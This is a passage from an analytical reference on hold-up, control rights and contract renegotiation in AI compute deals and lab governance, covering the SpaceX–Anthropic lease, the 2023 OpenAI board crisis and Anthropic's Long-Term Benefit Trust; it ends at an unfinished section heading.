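Amazon has somewhat more at stake than Google. By Sean's calculation, Anthropic's minimum payment equals about 19% of the roughly $578 billion in contracted future sales that Amazon's cloud business reported at the end of September. A new user of Amazon's Trainium chips would also need suitable software. But Anthropic would find it hard to leave too, and harder as it moves more work onto those chips. An announcement carried by its investor GIC describes Amazon's cloud as Anthropic's primary cloud provider and training partner. The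 minimum payment protects Amazon if Anthropic needs less computing than expected, but only as long as Anthropic can pay.

With Microsoft, delivery can shift the weaker bargaining position from Microsoft to Anthropic. Anthropic can cancel a block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver, so Microsoft could spend money on a late project and lose its customer. Microsoft had already told investors in October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving later than planned. After delivery, Anthropic can no longer cancel on those grounds and still owes the minimum.

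Neither Broadcom nor Anthropic can cancel the leases unless there is a default, so Anthropic owes the rent even if it no longer wants the chips. If Broadcom accepts notes for the rent, delivery increases its exposure, because it will have handed over the chips before receiving that money. If Anthropic cannot pay, Broadcom will have fewer other renters to choose from, because Anthropic's agreement with Google and Broadcom is for TPUs.

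The dependence between OpenAI and Microsoft looks more even. Microsoft has many other cloud customers and its own uses for computing power, but it owns part of OpenAI and licenses its models, so an interruption that damaged OpenAI would damage Microsoft's investment. OpenAI can buy computing power from Oracle and others, but it could not quickly replace the capacity its services already run on.

Oracle is probably more locked in than OpenAI while it is building the data centres, because if OpenAI left, it would have to find other customers for an enormous amount of capacity. A continuing shortage of capacity would make that easier. If the shortage ended with the data centres half finished, OpenAI would be in a strong position to ask for a lower price, unless the undisclosed terms prevent it. OpenAI would become more dependent on Oracle as its own customers began using the finished machines,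 while its payments would gradually cover Oracle's building costs and leave Oracle less locked in.

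## Hold-up: how sunk investment becomes bargaining power

A company that expects to become locked in can estimate how much a partner could later demand. In economists' standard model of hold-up, that estimate affects the company's decision to invest.

### Invest, learn, bargain, trade

The model has four steps. First, one party, the investor, decides whether to spend money on something useful mainly in this relationship. Both parties then learn the conditions they face, such as what the customer needs and what it costs to supply. Next, they bargain over whatever their contract left open. Finally, they either trade or separate and take their outside options.

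Suppose the investment costs 30 and adds 50 of value, all of which disappears if the parties separate. Investing would produce a net gain of 20. But by the time they bargain, the investor has spent the 30 and cannot recover it, so they are dividing the whole 50. If they split it equally, the investor gets 25 and ends up 5 worse off than if it had done nothing. It foresees this and does not invest, so the partner misses out on the 25 it would have received without spending anything.

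The partner might try to prevent this by promising the investor 35, which would leave both better off. But once the investor has spent the money, the partner can get away with paying 25. Unless a court would enforce the promise, the investor has little reason to believe it.

A better outside option can solve the problem. If the investor could sell what it has made to someone else for 20, separating would destroy only 30 of the 50. That 30 is the quasi-rent, and the parties bargain only over it. The investor gets the 20 plus half of the 30, or 35 in total, so it invests.

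A contract can also solve the problem without covering every event. Suppose it fixes a price of 40, but some events would reopen the bargaining and reduce the investor's share to 25. If the chance of such an event is *q*, the investor expects to receive 40 − 15*q*, which is more than its cost of 30 as long as *q* is below two-thirds. A company may therefore be right to sign a contract even if it knows that its partner could hold it up.

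### When the partner wants a weaker safeguard

The following extension to safety is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers. A developer runs its services on one supplier's computing capacity. Instead of more money, the supplier demands a weaker safeguard, such as a shorter period of testing before release. Let *S* be what the safeguard is worth to the developer, *R* the damage to its reputation if it yields, *L* its loss if the supplier cuts it off, and *p* the chance that the supplier would really do so. The developer refuses if

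*S* + *R* > *p* × *L*

Suppose *S* is 40, *R* is 20 and *L* is 200. The developer refuses if it thinks the chance of being cut off is below 30%. If a second supplier could take over some of the work, *L* might fall to 100, and the developer would refuse at any chance below 60%. If *L* fell below 60, it would refuse even if it were certain that the supplier would cut it off.

The developer's reputation suffers only if people find out. If the developer could give in secretly, *R* would be zero and it would do so at a 20% chance instead of 30%. A supplier therefore has a reason to make such demands privately. Requiring developers to disclose changes to their safeguards would strengthen their bargaining position, even if nobody could forbid the changes.

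*S* includes only what the safeguard is worth to the developer. Suppose the testing also spares the public 500 in expected harm. If the threat amounts to an expected loss of 70, the developer is 10 better off giving up the testing, which is worth 60 to it, but the public loses 500. Unlike a payment of money, a safety concession can harm outsiders far more than it benefits either company.

*p* depends on what the supplier would want to do after a refusal. The data centre owner in the earlier example would lose 30 a year by evicting its tenant, so a tenant who knows this can refuse and expect the owner to back down. The threat is credible only if the owner would gain at least 30 a year in some other way. Another tenant might offer more, or the owner might need the machines itself. An owner that competes with its tenant might profit from the tenant's difficulties. An owner with many tenants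 might accept the loss to show the others that it carries out its threats.

For this reason, a small threat can be more effective than a large one. If there is only a 10% chance that the supplier will end the relationship, the developer's expected loss is 20 and it refuses. Late delivery of new capacity might cost the developer only 80, but it costs the supplier little and looks like an ordinary delay. If the developer thinks the supplier is 90% likely to carry out this threat, its expected loss is 72 and it yields.

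### The dispute over Fisher Body

For decades, economists have cited Fisher Body's dealings with General Motors as their main example of hold-up, but they disagree about whether any hold-up took place. Under a ten-year contract signed in 1919, General Motors paid Fisher its costs plus 17.6%. Klein, Crawford and Alchian argued in 1978 that this formula worked badly once demand for closed cars far exceeded what the companies had expected. A supplier that earns a percentage of its costs has little reason to reduce them. By their account, Fisher used too much labour and too little machinery, and refused to build its plants next to General Motors' assembly plants. General Motors ended the problem by buying the rest of Fisher in 1926.

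General Motors had already bought 60% of Fisher Body in 1919, which complicates the story. Three papers published in 2000 rejected the 1978 account. In *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, Ronald Coase, who founded the economic theory of the firm, found that Fisher had in fact put new plants close to General Motors' own. In *The Fable of Fisher Body*, Ramon Casadesus-Masanell and Daniel Spulber described a relationship based on trust and attributed the merger to General Motors' wish to coordinate production, secure its supply of bodies and employ the Fisher brothers as executives.

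Robert Freeland's *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration* reverses the usual account of General Motors and Fisher. It argues that GM bought the rest of Fisher largely to keep the Fisher brothers, and that the purchase made GM more vulnerable to them. Owning a supplier's factories does not stop its most valuable people from leaving. The brothers' threat to leave together prompted the remark about "almost a hold up" in 1934.

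Klein continued to defend the example. His later account places the hold-up in 1922. General Motors owned 60% of Fisher's shares by then, but a voting trust prevented it from using that majority to control Fisher until 1924, so its stake would not have ruled out a hold-up.

The locations of the plants are strong evidence against the 1978 version, because anyone can check where a company built. Klein's later version is harder to test. A buyer that agrees to better terms for its supplier during a boom may be giving in to a threat or paying what extra capacity is now worth, and the agreement can look the same in both cases.

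### How people behave in experiments

Laboratory experiments avoid this difficulty because the researchers set the costs and the rules. In *Promises, Threats and Fairness* (2004), Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson had a seller decide whether to spend 60 Swedish kronor to create 100. The buyer then proposed how to divide the 100, and if the seller refused, neither got any of it. The seller needed 60% to break even, as in the example above. If both players cared only about money, the buyer would offer almost nothing and the seller would accept, so a seller who foresaw this would not invest.

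Some sellers invested anyway, and the problem was less severe when players could send messages. A buyer could promise a fair division, or a seller could threaten to reject an unfair one. Sellers relied on their own threats as much as on buyers' promises, but the promises were more credible. Ellingsen and Johannesson explain this with a model of people who value both fairness and consistency. A fair-minded buyer wants to keep a promise to be fair, but a fair-minded seller may not want to carry out a threat that leaves both sides with nothing.

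*Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History* (1995), by Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe, reports an earlier experiment that shows how far people depart from the prediction. The researchers gave each player $10 and let one player in each pair send any part of it to an anonymous partner. They tripled whatever the first player sent, and the partner decided how much to return. A purely selfish partner would return nothing, so the first player should send nothing. But 30 of the 32 first players sent money. On average, first players sent $5.16 and got back $4.66.

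So people invest more than the simple model predicts, though in this experiment the average investor lost a little by doing so. The results are weaker evidence about companies, whose managers negotiate over billions of dollars and answer to shareholders. But they suggest that an unenforceable assurance from a partner can have some value.

### The SpaceX and Anthropic lease

Elon Musk has given Anthropic such an assurance. His company SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic and also competes with it. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, had built the data centre to train its Grok models.

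Musk had called Anthropic "evil" three months earlier (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*). He now wrote that he had met senior members of its team and been impressed by their efforts to make Claude good for humanity. He added that SpaceX kept the right to take back its computing capacity if Anthropic's models acted in ways that "harm humanity". Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumed that Musk himself would decide what counted as harm, and called this a new kind of supply risk for Anthropic.

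SpaceX published the price two weeks later, when it filed to sell shares. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while SpaceX made the capacity available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the total at nearly $45 billion, but either company could end the deal on 90 days' notice.

In late May, Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the capacity back if computing power became "super tight", and that it would give Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp". The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* presents his account as contradicting reports of a three-year agreement.

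The two descriptions may be compatible. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's comparison of the two companies' filings, reports that under SpaceX's final prospectus of June 12, either side could give 90 days' notice after an initial three months. Those periods add up to about 180 days, so Musk may have been giving the shortest time for which the lease bound the companies, while the prospectus gave the longest time it could run.

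By autumn, the lease was larger and neither side could leave as early as before. In September, *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic's draft filing put the lease's maximum at $84.5 billion. The filing Anthropic published on October 26 put it at $120.5 billion, under several agreements the companies had signed or amended since May.

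| Term | SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026 | Anthropic's filing, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion, from December |
| Total if the agreements run to the end | About $44 billion to $46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| End of the agreements | May 2029 | During 2029 |
| When either side may first give notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for another |
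| Earliest possible exit | Early November 2026 | Early April and late May 2027 |

*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the amended filing of November 2 kept the 90-day exit after those two dates. The $120.5 billion is therefore a maximum, and *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) notes that the companies can reduce or cancel the spending under certain conditions.

### Whether the right to reclaim is in the contract

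The contracts made public with the October filings do not settle whether SpaceX has the right Musk described. Roytburg reported in May that the companies' press release did not mention it. SpaceX did not file its agreements with Anthropic, and argued to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that it did not have to. Rijo's inventory of the 33 documents attached to Anthropic's October filing includes financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but no lease with SpaceX. As both companies have described them, the termination terms give each the same right to leave on notice and do not mention harm to humanity.

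The contracts could still contain such a clause, since a prospectus summary leaves out a great deal. But SpaceX can leave without giving a reason once the initial periods end, so a right to reclaim the capacity would add something only if SpaceX could use it before then or without waiting 90 days.

On its face, Musk's condition would make Anthropic more careful, whereas the supplier in the illustration above wants a weaker safeguard. A supplier that refused to run a dangerous model could be a useful check on a developer. But "harm humanity" is at least as vague as the AGI definition in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, and Musk has proposed no independent panel to apply it. He would apply it himself while owning a competing AI business. Anthropic could not easily know whether a safety complaint from SpaceX was sincere, or what it would have to change to satisfy Musk.

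SpaceX has since leased Anthropic more capacity instead of taking any back. Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026) reports that in July, Musk called Anthropic the current leader in AI and promised never to cut it off in a way that would really hurt it. The article cites his lawsuit against OpenAI as a reason not to rely on his word alone. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026) reports that in November, he said Anthropic could seek another 10 gigawatts. That would be about 30 times the capacity of Colossus 1.

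### How credible a threat from SpaceX would be

SpaceX has given the best argument that it could afford to lose Anthropic. In a June 1 letter to the SEC, it said that the capacity Anthropic leases "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because of the shortage, or used for SpaceX's own models. If so, ending the lease would cost SpaceX little, and a threat to do so would be credible. But SpaceX had a reason to play down its dependence on the contracts, because it would have had to file them if that dependence were substantial.

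Among SpaceX's other customers, Google agreed to pay about $920 million a month through June 2029, according to Begeek, and the developer Reflection AI agreed to pay $150 million a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). Together, those payments are only about a third of what Anthropic will owe each month from December. SpaceX would have to find several more customers of that size, or one very large one.

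Using Colossus 1 for Grok may not be an attractive alternative either. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres. The building costs are sunk, so almost any rent above the cost of power and staff is better for SpaceX than leaving the chips idle. Antoine Chkaiban, an analyst at New Street Research, told Roytburg that Musk would not want "multiple billions of dollars of GPUs sitting idle".

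SpaceX also depends heavily on a customer it does not name, which supplied 34.5% of its revenue, or about $5.0 billion, in the third quarter. Bloomberg reported in October that the customer was Anthropic, and Cape Fear Advisors finds that the payments fit a lease growing from the June rate towards the October one. Losing that revenue, even for a few months while it found new tenants, would be expensive for a company that had just sold shares to the public.

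Anthropic would have trouble too. A year of SpaceX capacity costs about $37 billion at the full rate, and Anthropic expects to pay about $46 billion for its committed longer-term capacity in the year to September 2027. Since short-term capacity costs more, SpaceX's share of the computing power would be smaller than its share of the payments, but still very large. Cape Fear Advisors notes that SpaceX can give notice well before much of Anthropic's planned new capacity arrives. Anthropic has $213.8 billion of commitments that one side can still terminate or that depend on conditions such as a supplier's financing. It expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027.

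Anthropic's exposure comes more from scarce computing capacity than from specific investment. Colossus uses ordinary Nvidia chips, and Anthropic already runs its software on such chips elsewhere. The closest thing to a sunk investment is the business it has built on the extra capacity. It raised usage limits for some customers as soon as it signed the lease, and lowering them again would drive some of those customers to competitors. Andrew Moore, a former head of Google Cloud's AI business, told Roytburg that Anthropic would have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months ahead. Such plans reduce *L* only if someone else has capacity to rent.

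### Exposure without a known hold-up

The lease exposes both companies to hold-up, but there is no public evidence that either has held up the other. Such evidence would be a demand for better terms that Anthropic accepted because it could not replace the capacity. The monthly payment has risen to about two and a half times the June rate, but Anthropic is also getting more capacity. The October figures omit the number of chips, so outsiders cannot tell whether the price per chip rose. No one has reported that SpaceX asked Anthropic to change a safeguard.

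The amendments also delayed the dates on which either side can leave. The delay reduced SpaceX's leverage somewhat, because it can no longer threaten to take the capacity back over the winter. It also stopped Anthropic from leaving while SpaceX was adding capacity for it. A company preparing to exploit its customer would be less likely to agree to the delay, unless it received a higher price in return.

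The 90-day exit is ordinary flexibility. SpaceX wanted to be able to use its own machines, and Anthropic plans to replace expensive short-term capacity as its long-term capacity arrives. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* reports that Musk told investors in June that the companies might renew the deal at a lower, equal or higher price, or let it end. A party that signs a short lease after such a warning has little reason to be surprised if the market price is higher when the lease ends. Hold-up is defined by comparing the new terms with what the investor expected, so a rise in line with the market would not qualify.

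A demand for more than the market price would be different, as would a demand about how Anthropic trains or releases its models. Anthropic will be most exposed to such demands from January 2027, when SpaceX can first give notice, until enough of the replacement capacity is running. If the shortage of computing power eases before then, Anthropic could gain the advantage and use the same 90-day exit to ask for a lower rent.

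## Control rights: who decides when the agreement is silent

When a contract does not cover a situation, somebody still has to decide. If the glassworks' contract with the jam factory leaves open whether the furnace may also make bottles for a brewery, the owner of the furnace decides. This is the residual control right described earlier, and economists have used it since the 1980s to explain why ownership matters.

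### Who should own the plant

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), by Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, defines owning an asset as holding the residual control rights over it, meaning the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Ownership changes what each party has if bargaining fails, and therefore how much each will invest beforehand, though either can still drive a hard bargain.

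Suppose the manager of the glassworks can spend 30 to develop a better process, which adds 50 of value when she supplies the jam factory. If she owns the plant and she and the factory stop working together, she can still use the process to make jars for distant buyers, where it adds 20. She therefore gets 20 plus half of the remaining 30, or 35, so she invests. If the jam factory owns the plant, it can lock her out, and her process is worth nothing without a furnace. She would then get only half of the 50, or 25, so she does not invest.

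The jam factory can also invest by spending 14 to design its own jars, which adds 24 in value. If it owned the plant, it could secure 8 of that value by hiring someone else to make the jars. It would get that 8 plus half of the remaining 16, for a total of 16, so it would invest. Without the plant, it would get only half of the 24, which is less than the 14 it would spend, so it would not invest.

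Only the owner of the plant invests. The manager's investment produces a net gain of 20 and the jam factory's a net gain of 10, so the manager should own the plant. If the jam factory owns it today, both can gain if it sells the plant to her. Giving each a veto over the plant's use would be the worst choice, because neither could use it without the other's consent, so neither would invest.

Hart and John Moore extended the theory to larger groups in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990). An owner has power over employees because the owner can shut them out of the assets they need for their work. But nobody can own the employees' skills. If a furnace is useless without one particular engineer, that engineer is in a strong position whoever owns the furnace. By Hart and Moore's reasoning, the engineer should own it.

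### When control should change hands

In *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (1992), Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton considered a founder who has no spare cash and needs an investor's money. The investor cares only about the financial return, while the founder also values running the company.

Suppose closing the company would return 60 to the investor. If business is good, continuing would return 50 to the investor and be worth another 30 to the founder. Continuing is better overall, but an investor in control would close the company, and the founder couldn't afford to pay the 10 needed to keep it open. If business is bad, continuing would return only 20 to the investor and be worth 15 to the founder. Closing is now better overall, but a founder in control would continue unless the investor paid at least 15. An investor who expected to make such payments might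 never fund the company.

The solution is to give the founder control in good times and the investor control in bad ones. An ordinary loan works roughly like this, since the lender has little say until the borrower misses a payment.

A company could use the same idea for safety by letting its managers decide until a warning sign appeared, and then passing control to a body that represents the public. But a court can verify a missed payment much more easily than a warning sign about an AI model. The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI also depended on an event that was hard to verify.

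A company can settle in advance who will decide how to respond to a danger, even if nobody can yet describe the danger well enough to write a term about it. The power to stop a release or dismiss the chief executive may then protect the public more than a detailed policy would. But these economic models assign control to encourage investment, and none of the parties in them represents the public. Giving control to a safety body that invests nothing may make investors less willing to contribute. That control is also of little use if the people and assets it covers can go elsewhere.

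### The OpenAI board in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 its board moved the business into a for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion. By 2023 Microsoft owned 49% of the subsidiary and had committed up to $13 billion. According to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), the nonprofit's directors chose their own successors, fully controlled the subsidiary and appear to have had no duty except to the nonprofit's mission. OpenAI advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

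On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive and as a director. Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, resigned in protest. Microsoft had only a few minutes' warning. It publicly supported OpenAI and the interim chief executive, Mira Murati, but privately pressed for Altman's return, as did other investors.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. On November 19 the board replaced Murati with another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear. Microsoft then announced that Altman, Brockman and colleagues would join it to lead a new AI research team.

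The next day, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The signers included Murati and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who as a director had helped remove Altman. On November 22 the board gave in, and all the remaining directors except Adam D'Angelo agreed to step down. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

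Throughout those five days the board kept formal control of the company that held OpenAI's models and contracts. But it could not keep the employees, and Microsoft could offer them jobs, computing power and a licence to technology they already knew. The employees' outside option was probably almost as good as staying, and if they left, the board would have had a company with about 70 people.

The threat to move to Microsoft gave even a director willing to see the company destroyed a reason to give in. The employees could have continued the same work there, where the board had no authority over them. By refusing, the board would have lost its influence without stopping the research.

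It is less clear that the board was trying to enforce a safety commitment. Fried and Reiter think that safety concerns were at least part of its motive. However, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. Employees could have made the same threat to leave over a safety decision, but signing a letter is easier than changing jobs, and nobody knows how many would have left.

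Employees' financial interests may make such threats more likely. Fried and Reiter cite a *Harvard Law Review* note arguing that employees paid in shares will care more about profit than about a company's social mission.

### What the nonprofit kept in 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed making its nonprofit a large shareholder without control. The investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on a restructuring that would remove the limit on investors' profits. But OpenAI needed approval from the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit was incorporated, and California, where it had significant operations. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. The attorneys general approved the final plan that October.

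Investors got the unlimited profits they wanted, while the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept its control. The Foundation holds only 26% of the company's shares but can appoint and remove every director. The company's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in decisions about safety and security. According to Stokel-Walker, OpenAI's memorandum with California lets the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

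These powers apply even when nobody predicted the particular danger. The episode also shows how requiring an outsider's consent can protect a safeguard. OpenAI had proposed giving up the nonprofit's control, and its investors would presumably have been glad, but they could not make that change on their own.

In practice, Altman or a designated alternate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to intervene to stop a release. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in such a position it is hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Exceptions include Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and sits only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

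Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who wrote the paper with Idan Reiter, doubts that the arrangement is final. He told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the arrangement if it made selling shares to the public difficult. The attorneys general can refuse to approve a new structure, but their approval does not affect whether employees stay.

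### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic divides control between a trust and its seven co-founders. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees, who must have no financial interest in the company. In its October 2026 filing, Anthropic gave the trust the right to elect a majority of the board, currently four of seven directors.

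The founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Issuing more stock cannot dilute this voting power (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The trust and the founders together can elect every director (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

| Who | Powers | Main limits |
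|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No authority over strategy or daily management |
| Co-founders | 50.1% of general votes, including the election of the other three directors | If most of them cannot agree, their share votes as the public does; it lapses once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days |
| Public shareholders | 49.9% of general votes | Cannot outvote the founders |
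| Employees | Votes on certain limited matters | Lose their special voting stock if they join a competitor |
| Amazon, Google and other strategic partners | No votes on their special class of shares, except where the law requires them | These shares generally gain votes only when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |

The trust's majority depends on one of its four directors whom it does not fully control. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that if the trust chooses this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and send the decision to a vote of employees. Anthropic's president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust can therefore fill only three seats without risking a veto, the same number as the founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic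 Files Its S-1*, likewise concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

An empty board seat can also change who decides. In early October 2026 the trust had filled only three of its four seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong, reports that under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties. He would therefore have had the deciding vote if the trust's three directors had disagreed with the other three.

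People have also questioned whether stockholders could abolish the trust. The trust's outside lawyers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough majority of stockholders could amend it without the trustees' consent. They called this a "failsafe", and the required majority was to rise over time. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

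loops found no such override in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic attached to its October filing. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure now requires substantial agreement among several parties. If the failsafe still depends on a general vote of stockholders, outside investors can't use it without the founders. The founders and enough outside investors could still use it together.

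Even a secure majority would give the trust only indirect influence over a dangerous release, because the trust elects the directors, who supervise the managers who run the company. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for Anthropic's managers to defer to the board on such a decision. The trustees might also fail to recognise a technical danger. They include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, a physicist, and experts in global health and national security. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

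### Investors' money and votes

Anthropic's agreements limit Amazon to 12% of the company and Google to 14.99%, but Zinner reports that each can waive its own limit. The limits therefore do little to protect Anthropic from an investor that wants a larger stake. The investors' lack of voting rights protects Anthropic more, because holding more non-voting shares would still not let either company choose directors.

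Google may also defer the funding tied to Anthropic's revenue targets if Anthropic misses them. This resembles Aghion and Bolton's model, since the investor gains a decision right when business is bad. Delaying a new AI model for a long time, even for safety reasons, could reduce Anthropic's revenue enough to let Google defer the funding.

Google's funding has become less important since Anthropic went public in November. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google bought about $10 billion of stock alongside the offering, which reduced the further financing Anthropic could request from $20 billion to $10 billion. Anthropic estimated that it would keep about $117 billion from the offering and a simultaneous private sale. It could therefore do without Google's remaining money much more easily than without Google's computing capacity.

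### Whether formal control can hold

Supporters of these structures can argue that somebody has to decide about dangers no contract describes, and that investors have a financial reason to decide badly. Fried and Reiter accept that governments have limited ability to regulate such a fast-moving technology and that guardians inside the companies could benefit society. By guardians they mean people who appoint their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission.

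Critics usually argue that guardians will give way whenever the company needs money, partners or staff. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may also do too much, hurting investors and achieving the opposite of what they intended. Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to independent directors with power to protect the company's social mission. In 2021 these directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's right to sell its products. Unilever overrode them the next year and gave the licensee permanent rights.

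They draw a similar lesson from OpenAI, where Altman stayed, all but one of the directors who had removed him left the board, and several researchers known for their concern about safety later left the company. Two companies are a very small sample, though, and Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes they discuss. Both cases do support the narrower point that directors can have formal authority while others can still move what the directors are trying to control out of their reach. At Ben & Jerry's others transferred a licence, and at OpenAI they threatened to transfer staff.

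Before Anthropic's share sale, Fried argued that the company's failsafe made its trust workable, because guardians who feared dismissal would not push investors too far. This is also a weakness for the public, because a trust that backs down when investors are angry enough may be unable to insist on the most expensive precautions. If only one or two companies have guardians, Fried and Reiter expect competitors to take the profitable opportunities those companies refuse.

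Anthropic's new structure gives most of the general votes to the founders, who are among the people the company would find hardest to replace. This is close to what Hart and Moore recommend, and it makes the company harder for an outside investor or supplier to control. But it offers less protection if the founders decide to weaken a safeguard. The trust's directors could try to dismiss Dario Amodei, as OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, but they would have to consider how many of the other founders and employees would follow him to a competitor.

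## Renegotiation: how Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement

Two companies can change any term of their contract if both agree, including those that set who makes decisions. Microsoft and OpenAI have changed their agreement at least three times since the start of 2025. If the changes came from pressure rather than from new facts, the current terms may last only until one company again gains more bargaining power.

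### Adaptation, pressure and breach

Suppose the jam factory's customers now want smaller jars, which the glassworks can make at little extra cost. The two firms amend their contract and both earn more. This is efficient adaptation, because new facts had made the old terms wasteful. In a strategic renegotiation, one firm uses new leverage to get better terms for itself, as the jam factory did when it demanded a lower price once the plant was running. A breach happens without the other firm's agreement, as when the jam factory promises to buy only from the glassworks but then buys elsewhere. The glassworks can then sue.

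Outsiders can often recognise a breach if the contract is clear, but both kinds of renegotiation end in a new contract that both firms have signed. Suppose the glassworks asks for more money, saying its furnace has become expensive to run. If a court could verify that cost, the firms could have tied the price to it from the start. To judge whether the request is honest, an outsider needs to know the same cost that the firms were unable to write into their contract.

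*Contracts as Reference Points* (Hart and Moore, 2008) explains that the law requires parties to renegotiate in good faith, but that judges find good faith hard to monitor. They often look for an objective justification, such as an extra service that raised the seller's costs. That approach suits a change in one price better than a settlement that changes ten terms at once.

### How expected renegotiation distorts investment

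Even a renegotiation that keeps both firms trading can do harm if they expect it. Hart and Moore showed in 1988 that the parties' freedom to replace their contract severely limits what the original can achieve. In their model, a court can see whether the firms traded but not which one refused, so neither pays a penalty for refusing.

Suppose the glassworks has agreed to supply a batch of jars for 40. The jars are worth 70 to the jam factory, but the cost of making them unexpectedly rises to 55. The glassworks would rather not deliver at 40, so the jam factory raises the price to 55, just enough to get its jars. If the glassworks had bought a better furnace that kept the cost to 50, the new price would have been 50, and the jam factory would have received the whole saving without paying for the furnace.

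The same thing happens in reverse if the jars cost 20 to make but their value to the jam factory falls to 35. The glassworks lowers the price to 35 to keep the sale. If the jam factory had spent money finding better uses for the jars and kept their value at 38, it would have paid 38. The firms always trade when they should, but each invests too little beforehand because the other sometimes gets the benefit.

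In this model, the price changes only when one party would prefer not to trade. Bluffing is useless because both parties know the true value and cost. Real companies know less about each other, so a threat may work even if the company making it would never carry it out.

### Signs that a renegotiation was strategic

Pressure is more likely if one side had recently found a better outside option, such as a second supplier, while the other had already made an investment it could not use elsewhere. It is also more likely if one side credibly threatened to withhold something. But a new supplier can also give both partners a reason to relax an exclusive contract, so these signs alone do not prove that one side pressured the other.

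To judge whether one firm pressured the other, it helps to know whether the new terms increased the joint gain or only changed its division. Suppose each firm would have earned 50 if both had kept to the old contract. If the new terms give them 60 and 55, both are better off, which is enough to explain why they agreed. If the new terms give them 70 and 30, the total is unchanged and the second firm loses 20. It would be unlikely to agree to that unless it feared that the first would stop performing its side of the contract.

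If the new terms are worth 75 to the first firm and 40 to the second, the total rises to 115, but the second firm is still worse off than under the old contract. That renegotiation is both efficient and strategic. Many real renegotiations may be like this, but companies seldom publish the numbers needed to tell.

### From 2019 to January 2025

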